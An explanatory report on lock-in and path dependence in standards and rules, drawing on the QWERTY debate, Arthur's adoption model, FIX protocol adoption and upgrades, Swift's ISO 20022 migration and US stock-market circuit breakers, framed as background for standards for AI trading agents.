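# Lock-in in early standards for autonomous AI agents in finance

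## What lock-in is and how to recognise it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. In finance those actions are mostly payments and orders to buy or sell securities. To trade, an agent has to send messages to a broker (a firm that executes investors' orders) or an exchange (a market where buy and sell orders meet) in a format the recipient can read. Somebody also has to decide which checks the agent's orders must pass and who is legally responsible when an order goes wrong. In 2026 technology companies, brokers and regulators are making many of these decisions for the first time. Economists have argued for about forty years over how easily people can undo such decisions, mostly using typewriters and video recorders as examples.

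A standard is an agreed way of doing something, whether a technical specification such as a message format or just a common practice. A rule is a duty that a regulator, a law or an exchange imposes, so a firm that ignores one risks a penalty and not just the inconvenience of ignoring a standard. Lock-in is when a standard or rule persists because changing it is too burdensome for each party, even if they would now prefer another. The intervention window is the period before lock-in, when the standard or rule can still change without a crisis, a mandate or a coordinated move by most users.

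Lock-in is one kind of what economists call path dependence. Puffert (2024), in *Path Dependence*, describes this as outcomes depending on the sequence of earlier outcomes, as well as on what people now intend. One common source is the network effect, in which a standard is worth more to each user the more others use it. For example, investors and brokers exchange orders in a format called FIX, and a fund that can send FIX messages can reach every broker that reads them.

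### Typewriters and early leads

The most famous case is the keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, told the story of Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters in Sholes's machine tended to clash and jam, and Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. (They moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman peck out TYPE WRITER without leaving it.)

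QWERTY still had little hold on the market at the start of the 1880s, when by David's estimate the United States had barely 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs had no typebars, which removed the original reason for the layout. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

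David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. Employers bought machines and typists bought training, and each side's choice made the matching choice more valuable to the other. The more typists knew QWERTY, the cheaper it became to run an office on it. Retraining a typist was expensive and rearranging the keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. The layout stuck even though the keys were easy to change because, as can happen with other standards, the switching cost (what a party must spend or risk to move from one standard to another) fell on the people who had learned it.

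The mathematics came from the economist W. Brian Arthur, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in the article that made the idea famous, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment, and keeps it. Half of them, the R type, naturally prefer A; the other half, the S type, prefer B. The payoff also depends on $n_A$ and $n_B$, the numbers who have already adopted each:

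| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S adopter | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$, because R adopters naturally prefer A and S adopters naturally prefer B. If $r$ and $s$ are positive, each adoption of a technology makes it more attractive to the next adopter. An S adopter will choose A over B once A's lead, $n_A - n_B$, exceeds $(b_S - a_S)/s$, and an R adopter will choose B over A once B's lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$. Until the lead crosses one of these thresholds, it moves up or down by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. Such a random walk crosses one of the thresholds with probability one, and from then on everyone picks the leader and the lead can only grow. A single technology therefore takes the market, but even an observer who knows every payoff cannot tell in advance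 which one.

Suppose that everyone values their favourite technology at 1 point more than the other, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once one technology leads by 11 adopters, everyone who follows chooses it. If each adopter is equally likely to favour either technology, the lead behaves like a coin-toss random walk and reaches 11 after 121 adopters on average. In a market of a million users, the order in which the first hundred or so arrived would typically decide the outcome for everyone else.

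The result depends heavily on the sign of $r$ and $s$. If adoption makes a technology less attractive (hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out), the same model ends with the two technologies sharing the market about equally, whatever the order of adoption. Arthur also noted that two technologies can coexist if the gains from adoption level off. If they do not level off, it is hard to correct the outcome with a subsidy. A small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect, because the payoff gap widens with each new adopter, and a large one shifts the whole market and drives out the former winner.

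### A hundred firms

Adopters in Arthur's model choose once and never reconsider. Firms that already use a standard face a different problem, which a small invented example illustrates.

An industry has 100 firms. Each earns a base value plus 0.1 for every other firm on the same standard. The base is 10 on the old standard and 13 on the new one, so the new one is better for everybody. With all 100 on the old standard, each earns 10 + 9.9 = 19.9. With all 100 on the new one, each would earn 22.9. But a firm that moves alone gives up all 99 connections and earns 13. What a firm should do depends on how many others have already gone:

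| Other firms already on the new standard | Earnings if the firm stays | Earnings if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 34 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| 35 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| 60 | 13.9 | 19.0 |
| 99 | 10.0 | 22.9 |

The tipping point is 35 adopters, beyond which the remaining firms gain by following. Below it, no firm gains by moving on its own, although every firm would prefer that all of them had moved. The industry's total earnings fall from 1,990 at the start to 1,640 when 35 firms have moved, and do not return to 1,990 until 85 have.

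Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, identified the general problem. Where an installed base exists and firms must move to a new standard gradually, those that go first bear a disproportionate share of the temporary cost of being incompatible with the rest. The paper calls the result "excess inertia". It also describes the opposite, "excess momentum", in which a new standard spreads too readily because its early adopters ignore the users they leave stranded. The example can also produce excess momentum. Suppose moving costs each firm the equivalent of 4 a period. The industry as a whole would now do better to stay put, since 22.9 less 4 is 18.9. But if some outside push gets 55 firms across, each of the others gains by following, and all 100 end up worse off than before.

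The example also shows how an intervention window can close early. Suppose no firm has chosen a standard at first, and firms then adopt the old one in turn before the new one exists. When the new one appears, an uncommitted firm compares 13 from the new standard with 10 plus 0.1 for each firm already on the old one. Once 31 firms, less than a third of the industry, have adopted the old standard, an uncommitted firm joins them, and the better standard can no longer get started without help.

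All this assumes that firms look only at current numbers. If each firm expected the other 99 to move on the first of January, it would move too, and the tipping point would not matter. Arthur thought that expectations usually make things worse, since a technology can win because people believe it will. But expectations can also help firms switch, and critics of the theory built much of their case on that.

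### When staying put is no mistake

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent of those critics. David had called QWERTY "the wrong system", relying partly on a 1940s US Navy experiment in which the gains from retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard repaid the cost within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout.

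Later work has mostly supported them. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who held a patent on the alternative layout, wrote the Navy study. A government test of 20 typists, published in 1956, found the Dvorak group less accurate and recommended against a switch. Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY was close to the best layout for Sholes's machine. In a Mark Twain book of 145,000 words, letters with adjacent typebars follow one another only 146 times under QWERTY, against 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. That is good evidence against the "accident of history" story, but it has little bearing on whether QWERTY is the best keyboard now. Their test of that question is weak because it uses only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples in English. Still, nobody seems to have shown that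 the world loses much by keeping QWERTY, so it is a poor example of a costly error. The dispute does less damage to David's account of how trained typists keep a layout in use.

The more general objection came in 1995, when Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the persistence of an early choice does not prove it was a mistake. The choice may do no harm, as when somebody parts their hair on the left as a child and does so for life. It may also look wrong in hindsight although nobody could have known better at the time, which is regrettable but hardly a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis see a real error only if a better alternative existed, somebody knew or could have known of it, and a feasible way to reach it went unused. They call this "third-degree path dependence" and think it is rare.

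Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined a table of Arthur's in which the first adopter of technology A earns 10 and the first adopter of B earns 4, but B is better for everyone once there are more than 30 adopters. Arthur concluded that the market would lock in to A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that adopters who know the table and expect a large market can all choose B from the start. Even if adopters cannot coordinate, they argued, B's owner has a reason to pay the early ones and recover the money later. They calculated that with 100 adopters expected, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and B's owner up to 2,090, so B should win.

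Video recorders partly support this. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with a longer playing time, and outsold Betamax within months. Although the market had strong network effects, Betamax's early lead counted for little against a feature that buyers wanted and that companies had an interest in selling.

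The same reasoning applies to the hundred firms. Compensating each of the first 35 firms to switch for its loss at the moment it moves would cost 122.5 in total, and the industry would gain 300 in every period after the switch. A company that owned the new standard and could charge for it could profit by paying this compensation. But many standards have no such owner. Anyone can use an open message format for free, so nobody can collect the 300, and the 122.5 has to come from a trade association, a few large customers or a regulator. Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that organising this is a cost like any other, and that if nobody finds it worth paying, staying with the old standard is the efficient outcome. David blamed decentralised decision-making itself. Much of the disagreement is about whether a failure to coordinate counts as a cost or a mistake, which evidence about keyboards cannot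 settle.

Laboratory evidence leans towards the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts experiments from 2009 in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product over time, and found none. However, people in a laboratory do not have the years of training or the large stock of equipment on which David's argument rests. David later conceded, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

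A claim of harmful lock-in requires evidence of a better alternative that people knew about and could feasibly have adopted, even allowing for the difficulty of coordinating the switch. The fact that a standard has lasted a long time is not enough.

### Why rules last

Network effects explain much of the lock-in in message formats but less of the lock-in in rules. A regulator that wants all hundred firms on the new standard can set a date for the switch, so no firm has to be alone at 13. Even so, rules often last for decades.

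One reason is money already spent. Suppose a firm spent $5 million building systems to follow a rule, and running them costs $500,000 a year. Systems for a simpler rule would also cost $5 million to build, but only $200,000 a year to run. A regulator starting from nothing would pick the simpler rule. But the firm would have to spend another $5 million to save $300,000 a year, and would need nearly seventeen years to recover the money, so it will sensibly oppose the change. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, this outcome is not an error, provided nobody knew of the simpler rule at the start.

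People and firms also develop an interest in keeping a rule once it is in place. Vendors sell software that meets its requirements, and compliance staff and lawyers build careers on knowing it. Large firms may accept a burden that keeps smaller rivals out. So some of the rule's early opponents will eventually defend it.

Rules also come to depend on one another. Once a regulation defines "broker", later regulations, contracts and reporting forms borrow the definition. Anyone who wants to amend it has to work out how the change would affect all of them, so the safest course is usually to leave it alone.

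Finally, changing a rule takes work. In the United States, an agency that wants to amend or repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons for its decision, which opponents can then challenge in court. This takes staff time away from new problems, so an agency may know that a rule is mediocre and still, reasonably, never change it. Liebowitz and Margolis allow for this, noting that the cost of changing institutions can rule out an adjustment even after experience has revealed something better.

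David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, offers an explanation that covers both standards and rules. People can coordinate without central direction because shared experience has taught them what to expect of each other. The codes an organisation uses to communicate resemble long-lived capital equipment. Replacing them means losing the investment in the old codes and, for a while, not knowing what everybody else will do.

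### Too early to know, too late to change

It is hard to make the right choices about a technology before they harden. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980. While people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

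In the example of the hundred firms, a better standard can no longer enter unaided once 31 firms have adopted the old one. The experience of 31 firms may not be enough to reveal the old standard's faults, so there may be no time when those faults are known and a better standard can still enter unaided. A fault that shows up only in a market panic may stay hidden until the whole industry has adopted the standard.

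Collingridge did not think the situation hopeless, and Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment so that a technology does not become too embedded to alter. Each remedy has drawbacks. If the hundred firms split evenly between the two standards to keep both alive, they earn 16.4 on average, against 19.9 if they all use the worse standard. Whether keeping both standards is worth the lower earnings depends on how likely the early choice is to be wrong, which nobody knows yet.

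Theory does not say how long the window stays open in a real market, or who is in a position to use it. History can help with both, given the same four questions for each standard or rule:

1. Who could have changed the choice alone? It might be one company, a committee or a regulator, and for some standards the answer may be nobody, even at the beginning.
2. When did that stop being true? For a standard the evidence is mostly in the adoption figures, and for a rule it is more often the date by which firms had to comply. If somebody kept the power to change it throughout and never wished to, lock-in is the wrong word.
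3. What stopped it? Network effects, money already spent, organised interests and dependent rules are all candidates. So is the dull possibility that no better alternative was on offer.
4. What, if anything, reopened it? A market crash, a court, a mandate or a new technology can each do what no single firm could, and it matters a good deal whether the people who wanted the change had to wait for one.

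## The FIX protocol: fast adoption, slow upgrades

In the early 1990s most fund managers placed their orders by telephone or fax. In *A World Without FIX*, Healy recalls working on the broker's side, where he deciphered faxed lists of orders, rang clients back to check them, and realised too late that he had misheard an order and traded the wrong share. Some brokers offered electronic systems, but each had its own. Kaye writes in *The story of the FIX trading protocol* that a manager who wanted to trade electronically with five brokers needed five systems, sometimes with separate networks and screens, and that managers typically had up to 100 brokers to choose from. Bob Lamoureux, director of information at the fund manager Fidelity from 1991 to 1992, recalled in WatersTechnology's *WorldStreet's Lamoureux* that 184 communications lines came into Fidelity's trading floor.

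Suppose 50 managers each want to trade with 100 brokers, and every broker has its own format. Each manager has to build 100 interfaces, or 5,000 in all. With one common format, each of the 150 firms builds one. But each manager still has to connect to every broker, and all 5,000 connections need testing. A common format therefore reduces the building work much more than the testing, and the remaining testing mattered a great deal when new versions came along.

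In 1992, Fidelity and the broker Salomon Brothers began work on a shared format to automate reports of completed trades and "indications of interest", the messages in which a broker advertises shares it could buy or sell. According to Rapid Addition's *Brief History of the FIX Protocol*, the two firms first used the format in 1993 and called it SBX, for Salomon Brothers Exchange. It later became FIX, the Financial Information eXchange protocol.

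### One order, field by field

A FIX message is a line of text made up of numbered fields. Each field has a number (its "tag"), an equals sign and a value, and an invisible character marks its end. With a vertical bar standing in for that character, the core of an order might read `38=100|55=NVDA|40=1|54=1`. It comes from a sample that OnixS, a vendor of FIX software, publishes in its documentation. This is the whole order:

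| Tag | Field name | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | BeginString | FIX.4.2 | Version of the protocol |
| 9 | BodyLength | 118 | Characters between this field and the last one |
| 35 | MsgType | D | A new order for a single security |
| 49 | SenderCompID | ONIXS | Who is sending it |
| 56 | TargetCompID | CME | Who should receive it |
| 34 | MsgSeqNum | 2 | Second message from this sender |
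| 52 | SendingTime | 20240528-09:20:52.111 | When the message left |
| 11 | ClOrdID | 983532-3 | The sender's own reference for the order |
| 21 | HandlInst | 1 | Execute automatically, with no broker stepping in |
| 38 | OrderQty | 100 | Number of shares |
| 55 | Symbol | NVDA | Nvidia |
| 40 | OrdType | 1 | Market order, at the best price available |
| 54 | Side | 1 | Buy |
| 60 | TransactTime | 20240528-09:20:52.004 | When the sender created the order |
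| 10 | CheckSum | 017 | Error check |

The receiving system can count the characters between the BodyLength and CheckSum fields, which should come to 118 here. It can also add up the numeric codes of every character before the CheckSum field, divide by 256, and compare the remainder with that field. In this message the total is 6,673 and the remainder is 17, so the field reads 017. The system uses sequence numbers to detect lost messages. If message 5 arrives right after message 3, it requests message 4 again.

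None of these checks tests whether an order makes sense. FIX Trading Community's *FIX TagValue Encoding*, the official standard for writing such messages, includes a sample order from a fund manager for 5,000 IBM shares. Tag 40 marks it as a market order, which needs no price, but tag 44 gives a price of 15.75. One broker's system might ignore the price, while another might reject the order.

The designers deliberately left a good deal open. FIX Protocol Limited, the organisation that ran FIX, wrote in the preface to its *Financial Information Exchange Protocol (FIX) Version 4.2 with Errata 20010501* (2001) that the protocol "avoids over-standardization". It prescribed neither a network nor a security method, and expected firms' practices to converge as technology matured. Two firms that want to connect therefore have to agree on a network and a security method themselves, along with the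 version, the names that will identify them, the optional fields they will fill in and the meaning of any private fields. They usually record these choices in a document called the rules of engagement.

The two firms also have to agree on how their systems behave. Suppose a manager changes an order and, a moment later, changes it again. The 4.2 specification gives two scenarios for this. In one, the broker handles both changes in turn, and in the other it rejects the second because the first is still pending. FIX allows both, but a manager whose system expects one and gets the other may end up with the wrong number of shares. So the two firms run scripted tests of such cases before trading real money. Oxera's *What are the benefits of the FIX Protocol?* (2009), a study by an economics consultancy for FIX Protocol Limited, lists the steps: build the interface, write the scenarios, test them,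 and then certify the connection with the other firm.

### From two firms to an industry

In 1992 Fidelity and Salomon could have changed anything they liked in FIX, but they soon gave up that control. According to Rapid Addition, they invited the brokers Goldman Sachs and Robert Fleming and the fund manager Putnam to join them, and by 1994 a committee of firms was in charge. In January 1995 the committee publicly released version 2.7, which had 17 types of business message and 103 fields, covered only shares, and ran to fewer than 100 pages.

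The format was probably attractive because Salomon had given up control of it. A broker would have been reluctant to rebuild its systems around a format owned by a direct competitor. Even so, WatersTechnology's *Effort To Proselytize FIX In Europe Begins In Earnest* describes a group of American firms, led by Salomon and Fidelity's brokerage arm, lobbying their European counterparts to adopt it. The committee set up a company, FIX Protocol Limited, in 1999. A trust followed in 2005, and its deed keeps the protocol open and free of royalties. Nobody can compel anyone to use a particular version of FIX.

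Firms that decided to adopt FIX could switch quickly. American Century, an American fund manager, introduced it in 1996 and within three years was using it for more than 97 percent of its US trades. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, went from entirely manual trading in late 2002 to doing 80–90 percent of its trading through FIX a year later. Oxera collected these cases in interviews for a study that FIX's owner had paid for, so they show how fast adoption could be but may not be typical.

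In 1998 FIX's website listed nine vendors of FIX engines, the programs that write, send and read the messages. By 2008 it listed 115. This growth is an indirect network effect, in which more users attract more vendors, and competition among vendors makes it cheaper for the next user to join.

Exchanges adopted FIX without giving up their own formats. In a 2005 survey, 77 percent of 49 exchanges offered a FIX connection, but over 90 percent also offered a proprietary one, and about half thought less than a quarter of their volume came through FIX. New trading venues gained the most from FIX. Industry sources told Oxera that writing software for one European exchange's proprietary system could cost a broker as much as €50,000. Chi-X and other venues that opened around 2007 used FIX, so brokers could connect with software they already had.

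The chance to replace FIX as the common language between managers and brokers seems to have ended between 1995 and 2000. In August 2000, Hills reported in the Bank of England article *Common message standards for electronic commerce in wholesale financial markets* that most of the largest managers and brokers were using FIX, although many smaller brokers were not. By then, a firm that wanted a different format would have had to persuade its counterparties to support two formats. The change is hard to date more exactly because anyone can use FIX without registering and nobody keeps a central record.

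FIX itself failed to get into the market for handling what happens after a trade, where a rival had arrived first. At that stage, the manager tells the broker how to split the shares among its funds, and the two confirm the details. In Britain, Thomson Financial's proprietary OASYS Global system took virtually all of the market for electronic confirmation within a couple of years and kept it. Hills cites a 1998 estimate that only 0.2 percent of FIX messages were for splitting trades among funds.

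### Why firms stayed on old versions

Version 4.2 appeared in March 2000, and versions 4.3, 4.4 and 5.0 followed in 2001, 2003 and late 2006. Most firms stayed where they were. CameronTec, a vendor of FIX engines, surveyed its customers in early May 2010, about three and a half years after version 5.0 came out. Walsh, in *CameronFIX Survey Captures Latest Industry Views on FIX*, reported these results:

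| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Respondents using version 4.2 | 72% |
| Respondents using version 4.4 | 18% |
| Respondents using version 5.0 | 3% |
| FIX traffic on versions 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 | 80% |

These were one vendor's customers, and Walsh was its marketing chief, but the sample was fairly large by traffic, with more than 4,000 connections carrying 200 million messages a day. Other evidence points the same way. WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Dominate FIX 5.0 Uptake* reports a poll by FIX Protocol Limited, taken after the release of version 5.0, in which the largest group, 29 percent of respondents, still used version 4.0. Around 2007, a practitioner in *FIX user demographics*, a thread on FIX's own forum, could not recall seeing a single upgrade in six years.

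Comparable figures for later years are hard to find, but the old versions are still in use. The crypto exchange Kraken requires version 4.4 (*Header & Trailer*), and the trading platform QST accepts only 4.2 or 4.4.

This inertia differs from that in the earlier example of a hundred firms, where a firm that moved alone lost all its connections. A FIX engine can run several versions side by side, so one manager and one broker could move to version 5.0 without affecting anyone else. The broker Winterflood told CameronTec that it ran 4.0 and 4.2 connections together and used 5.0 for new connections to exchanges. It did not offer 5.0 to clients because none had asked for it.

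Clients had little reason to ask for an upgrade. Version 5.0 mostly added support for currency trading, post-trade processing, algorithms and new regulations, and managers could already trade ordinary shares in 4.2. Upgrading also meant retesting connections. If retesting one connection takes three days of staff time, a manager with 50 brokers would spend 150 days on it, with the risk that something would go wrong in live trading. Erika Bajer-Jurkovic of Deutsche Bank told CameronTec that firms feared different interpretations of FIX fields and "domino effects on the surrounding systems".

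Firms connecting for the first time were more willing to use a recent version. Euromoney's *Trading protocols* reports a 2005 survey in which 15 percent of sell-side firms (brokers and banks) and 25 percent of buy-side firms (investors such as fund managers) used version 4.4 to trade currencies, about two years after its release. Few of them would have had an older FIX connection for currencies to replace. The switching cost therefore seems to have been the main obstacle to upgrading, and the network effect a lesser one.

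In the CameronTec survey, 63 percent of customers said they would upgrade their FIX engine that year, and the reason they gave most often was better performance. Walsh took this as a sign of change, but a new engine can still send version 4.2 messages, so the figure may not mean that customers planned to move to a newer version of the protocol.

### New fields in old messages

Firms needed new features, but they got them without changing version. FIX lets two firms agree on private fields, and they can also borrow fields from later versions. Borsa Italiana, the Milan stock exchange, published an interface for version 4.2 that includes an item footnoted "Taken from FIX 4.3". The practitioner who had never seen an upgrade said clients and brokers simply agreed on extra fields.

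For *Expert Opinion on Standards in Global Financial Markets*, Milne and Parboteeah (2015) surveyed standards professionals in two rounds at Loughborough University. They invited about 70 people, and 15 completed each round. In the second round, 70 percent agreed that it is easier to "code around" a missing standard than to wait for the standards process. Everyone who answered agreed that volunteers do most of the work on standards and put their day jobs first. Everyone who answered also agreed that a firm's short-term wish to lock in its customers conflicts with adopting an open standard, which lets them leave. Some questions drew only five to ten answers, and Milne and Parboteeah acknowledge that their invitations favoured people who wanted more standardisation. Still, the complaint about volunteers fits an open protocol like FIX, because a firm can use a new standard field without having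 helped to design it and so has a reason to leave the work to others.

Private fields create more work as the number of connections grows. If ten brokers each invent a field for the same thing, a manager has to handle ten fields. Hills was already describing many "flavours" of FIX in 2000. In the CameronTec survey, Bajer-Jurkovic warned that firms' in-house specifications for algorithmic trading would be hard to migrate later.

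To address slow upgrades, FIX has stopped issuing versions, as Quinn and Klein explain in *The Industry Asks… Quickfire Questions On FIX Latest Standard*. FIX has two layers. The session layer opens the connection and deals with lost messages, and the application layer carries the business content, such as orders. Upgrading used to mean changing the session layer too, and the two firms' session layers have to match. FIX Latest is a single list of messages and fields that the organisation keeps extending. A firm can use anything on it without changing its session layer, so tag 8 can still read FIX.4.2 or FIX.4.4. The list has more than 160 messages and about 6,000 fields, compared with about 50 messages and 500 fields in version 4.2.

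With FIX Latest, two firms can add and test one field without changing anything else, and nobody has to coordinate a move or set a date. Klein, FIX's technical director, recommends adding fields whenever a firm is already testing that part of its system. He notes that many firms had already been borrowing newer fields to meet regulatory requirements, so the organisation was partly making an existing workaround official. But a firm can no longer tell which fields the sender supports just by seeing FIX.4.2 at the start of a message, so the two firms still need their rules of engagement.

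### A customer's threat and an operator's deadline

Some changes to FIX practice did spread, because somebody had the power to insist on them. The best example is three fields that a broker sends back after executing an order. Tag 29 shows whether the broker acted as an agent or traded from its own account, and tag 30 shows which market the trade took place on. Tag 851 shows whether the order added liquidity (it waited in the market until somebody traded with it) or removed it (it traded against a waiting order). Managers want this information to check how well a broker handled their orders, but brokers have less reason to volunteer it.

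Investment managers got the fields adopted by making them a condition of doing business. The head of dealing at one manager, interviewed for Global Trading's *FIX targets ‘machine-usable’ execution tags for AI agents*, said the fields "only worked because the buy side drew a line: no tags, no flow". He described uptake as "very high" but gave no figures. He also co-chairs a FIX committee, and there seems to be no other account, so the extent of the success is uncertain.

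The mechanism makes sense, however. A manager who makes this threat does not need the rest of the industry to act at the same time, since a single large client is worth more to a broker than the cost of filling in three fields. Managers had less reason to push for version upgrades, which would have required them to do half of the testing themselves in return for features that many of them did not need. They also did not need an upgrade to get the tags, since a broker can send tag 851, introduced in version 4.4, over a 4.2 connection.

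The other way to force a change is to own the network. Swift, a cooperative owned by banks, carries most payment messages between banks in different countries. Its older messages put names and addresses into a few short lines of text. ISO 20022 is a newer international standard that uses XML, which labels data so that computers can interpret it. It has separate fields for each part of an address and more room to explain what a payment is for. Swift announced in 2018 that cross-border payments would move to the new format.

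Swift's move to the new message format took seven years. Swift first planned to begin in November 2021, but postponed the start by a year to give banks more time, and then again to March 2023 after the European Central Bank delayed the launch of its own new payment system. From then until 22 November 2025, banks could send payment instructions in either format, and Swift translated for those that were not ready. The old fields were sometimes too short for the new data, so the translated copy lost part of it, which made it harder for banks to compare names and addresses with sanctions lists. After the deadline, Swift kept a paid conversion service as a fallback for banks that had not finished.

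So a firm date made the banks move, though it did not spare them much difficulty. FIX has no equivalent, because its messages travel over whatever line two firms choose and there is no network from which to exclude an old version. By 2009 FIX Protocol Limited no longer supported versions 2.7 and 3.0, but it could withhold only help with problems. Two firms that are happy with version 4.0 can use it for as long as they like.

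### The case for another format

Whether FIX's persistence has done harm depends on what firms could have used instead. The proprietary systems of the early 1990s were clearly worse for managers with many brokers. Healy thinks other common formats would probably have appeared without FIX. They might have been as good, which suggests that the choice of FIX mattered little.

The most serious candidate was XML. In 2000 Hills expected it to have a profound effect on financial messages and reported that FIX planned to move soon to an XML-based version, FIXML. WatersTechnology ran an interview with Lamoureux, who had helped write FIX, under the headline "XML Is Coming, Get Used To It". XML took over elsewhere, as in ISO 20022, but managers and brokers kept sending orders in numbered fields.

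There was some reason to prefer FIX's own format to XML. Hills's example of XML, a price of £24.95, takes 48 characters including the labels. FIX can express the same price and currency in 16, as `44=24.95|15=GBP|`. The difference hardly matters for a payment that takes hours, but by 2010 some trading firms were measuring their systems' delays in millionths of a second. For the fastest connections, the exchanges' own formats were better than either, and FIX did not prevent firms that needed the speed from using them.

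There is also little sign that FIX held back new ideas. Five of the 15 people in the first round of the Loughborough survey listed inhibiting innovation as a disadvantage of standards. Milne and Parboteeah accept in a footnote that an inefficient standard could do this in theory, but they find little evidence that standards have often been a major obstacle to technical innovation. FIX's record mostly supports them. Algorithmic trading spread among firms that were still using version 4.2, and a common format made it easier for new trading venues to open. CameronTec's chief technology officer complained in 2010 that the need for backward compatibility was a burden on FIX's development, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one than being unable to innovate.

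By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, the case for harmful lock-in to FIX's format is weak, but there is a stronger case against its loose rules. Rapid Addition traces the problem to version 2.7, which had only about 20 pages on how to use the protocol, so firms interpreted it in their own ways. A stricter manual would have taken little effort in 1995, although it might have put off some early adopters. Once hundreds of firms had built and tested systems around their own interpretations, tightening the rules meant that some of them had to change connections that already worked.

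In 2000, FIX's steering committee was already setting up a certification process to make sure different suppliers' systems were compatible. About 25 years later, a fund manager told a FIX working group that it had spent six months working out what its brokers' tags meant so that an AI agent could use them.

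## Circuit breakers: a rule revised mainly after crises

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading, or limits prices, after a large price move. American exchanges adopted one for the whole stock market in 1988 and have changed its thresholds three times since. The rule should be much easier to change than FIX, since an exchange can revise a threshold by replacing one number, with a regulator's approval. But the exchanges have mostly waited for a crash or a botched halt before revising the rule, even when they had known about a fault for years.

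### Planned halts instead of unplanned ones

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. As the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) recounts, the volume of orders crippled the New York Stock Exchange's system for routing them. Delays in the Federal Reserve's payment network slowed the money moving between banks, investors and clearinghouses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. Banks could not tell whether the clearinghouses were solvent, so they hesitated to lend. At one point over a fifth of the relevant New York stocks were not trading, and two Chicago exchanges suspended the options and futures that depended on them. (A future is a contract that fixes the price of a later sale.)

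A presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady concluded that the market had ended up with trading halts anyway, at the worst possible moment. It recommended planning halts in advance, since the alternative was the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" (quoted in President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998). The Working Group consists of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises stock exchanges, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures exchanges. In May 1988 it proposed specific triggers, and the exchanges adopted them that October. Trading stopped for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points.

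The halts were meant to give payment and credit systems time to catch up and investors time to find out what was happening. They were not expected to stop prices from falling. The Working Group wanted halts to be rare and to apply to every market at once. Shares, options and futures on the same companies are in effect one market, so if only one exchange closes, the sellers move to the others.

Because the stock and futures markets had to stop trading together, nobody could change the rule alone, even in 1988. Each exchange also writes its own rules, and the SEC can amend a stock exchange's rules itself but has no authority over the futures exchanges in Chicago.

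### How 250 points shrank

The 1988 rule set its triggers in points, so a fixed trigger represented a smaller percentage fall as the Dow rose. The halt first operated on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 554.26 points, from 7,715.41 to 7,161.15. The exchanges had by then raised the lower trigger to 350 points, which was 4.5 percent of the previous close.

| Date | Dow | Lower trigger | Share of index | Upper trigger | Share of index |
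|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | about 2,100 | 250 | 12% | 400 | 19% |
| July 1996 | about 5,500 | 250 | 4.5% | 400 | 7% |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715 | 350 | 4.5% | 550 | 7.1% |

In October 1997, the lower trigger would have had to be about 925 points to match the original 12 percent. The increase to 350 points had only restored it to its July 1996 level as a percentage of the index.

In 1988 the Working Group had expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers close to 12 and 20 percent, but by 1995 the SEC and the CFTC were already worried about the triggers. In July 1996 they approved shorter halts and urged the exchanges to raise the triggers, and they did so again in October. The exchanges then proposed 350 and 550 points. The SEC approved these levels in January 1997 but made clear that it thought they were too low. This inadequate increase is the only change to the thresholds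 that was made without a crisis.

The delay probably occurred because an outdated trigger does no harm until the market reaches it, and raising it required several competing exchanges and two regulators to agree.

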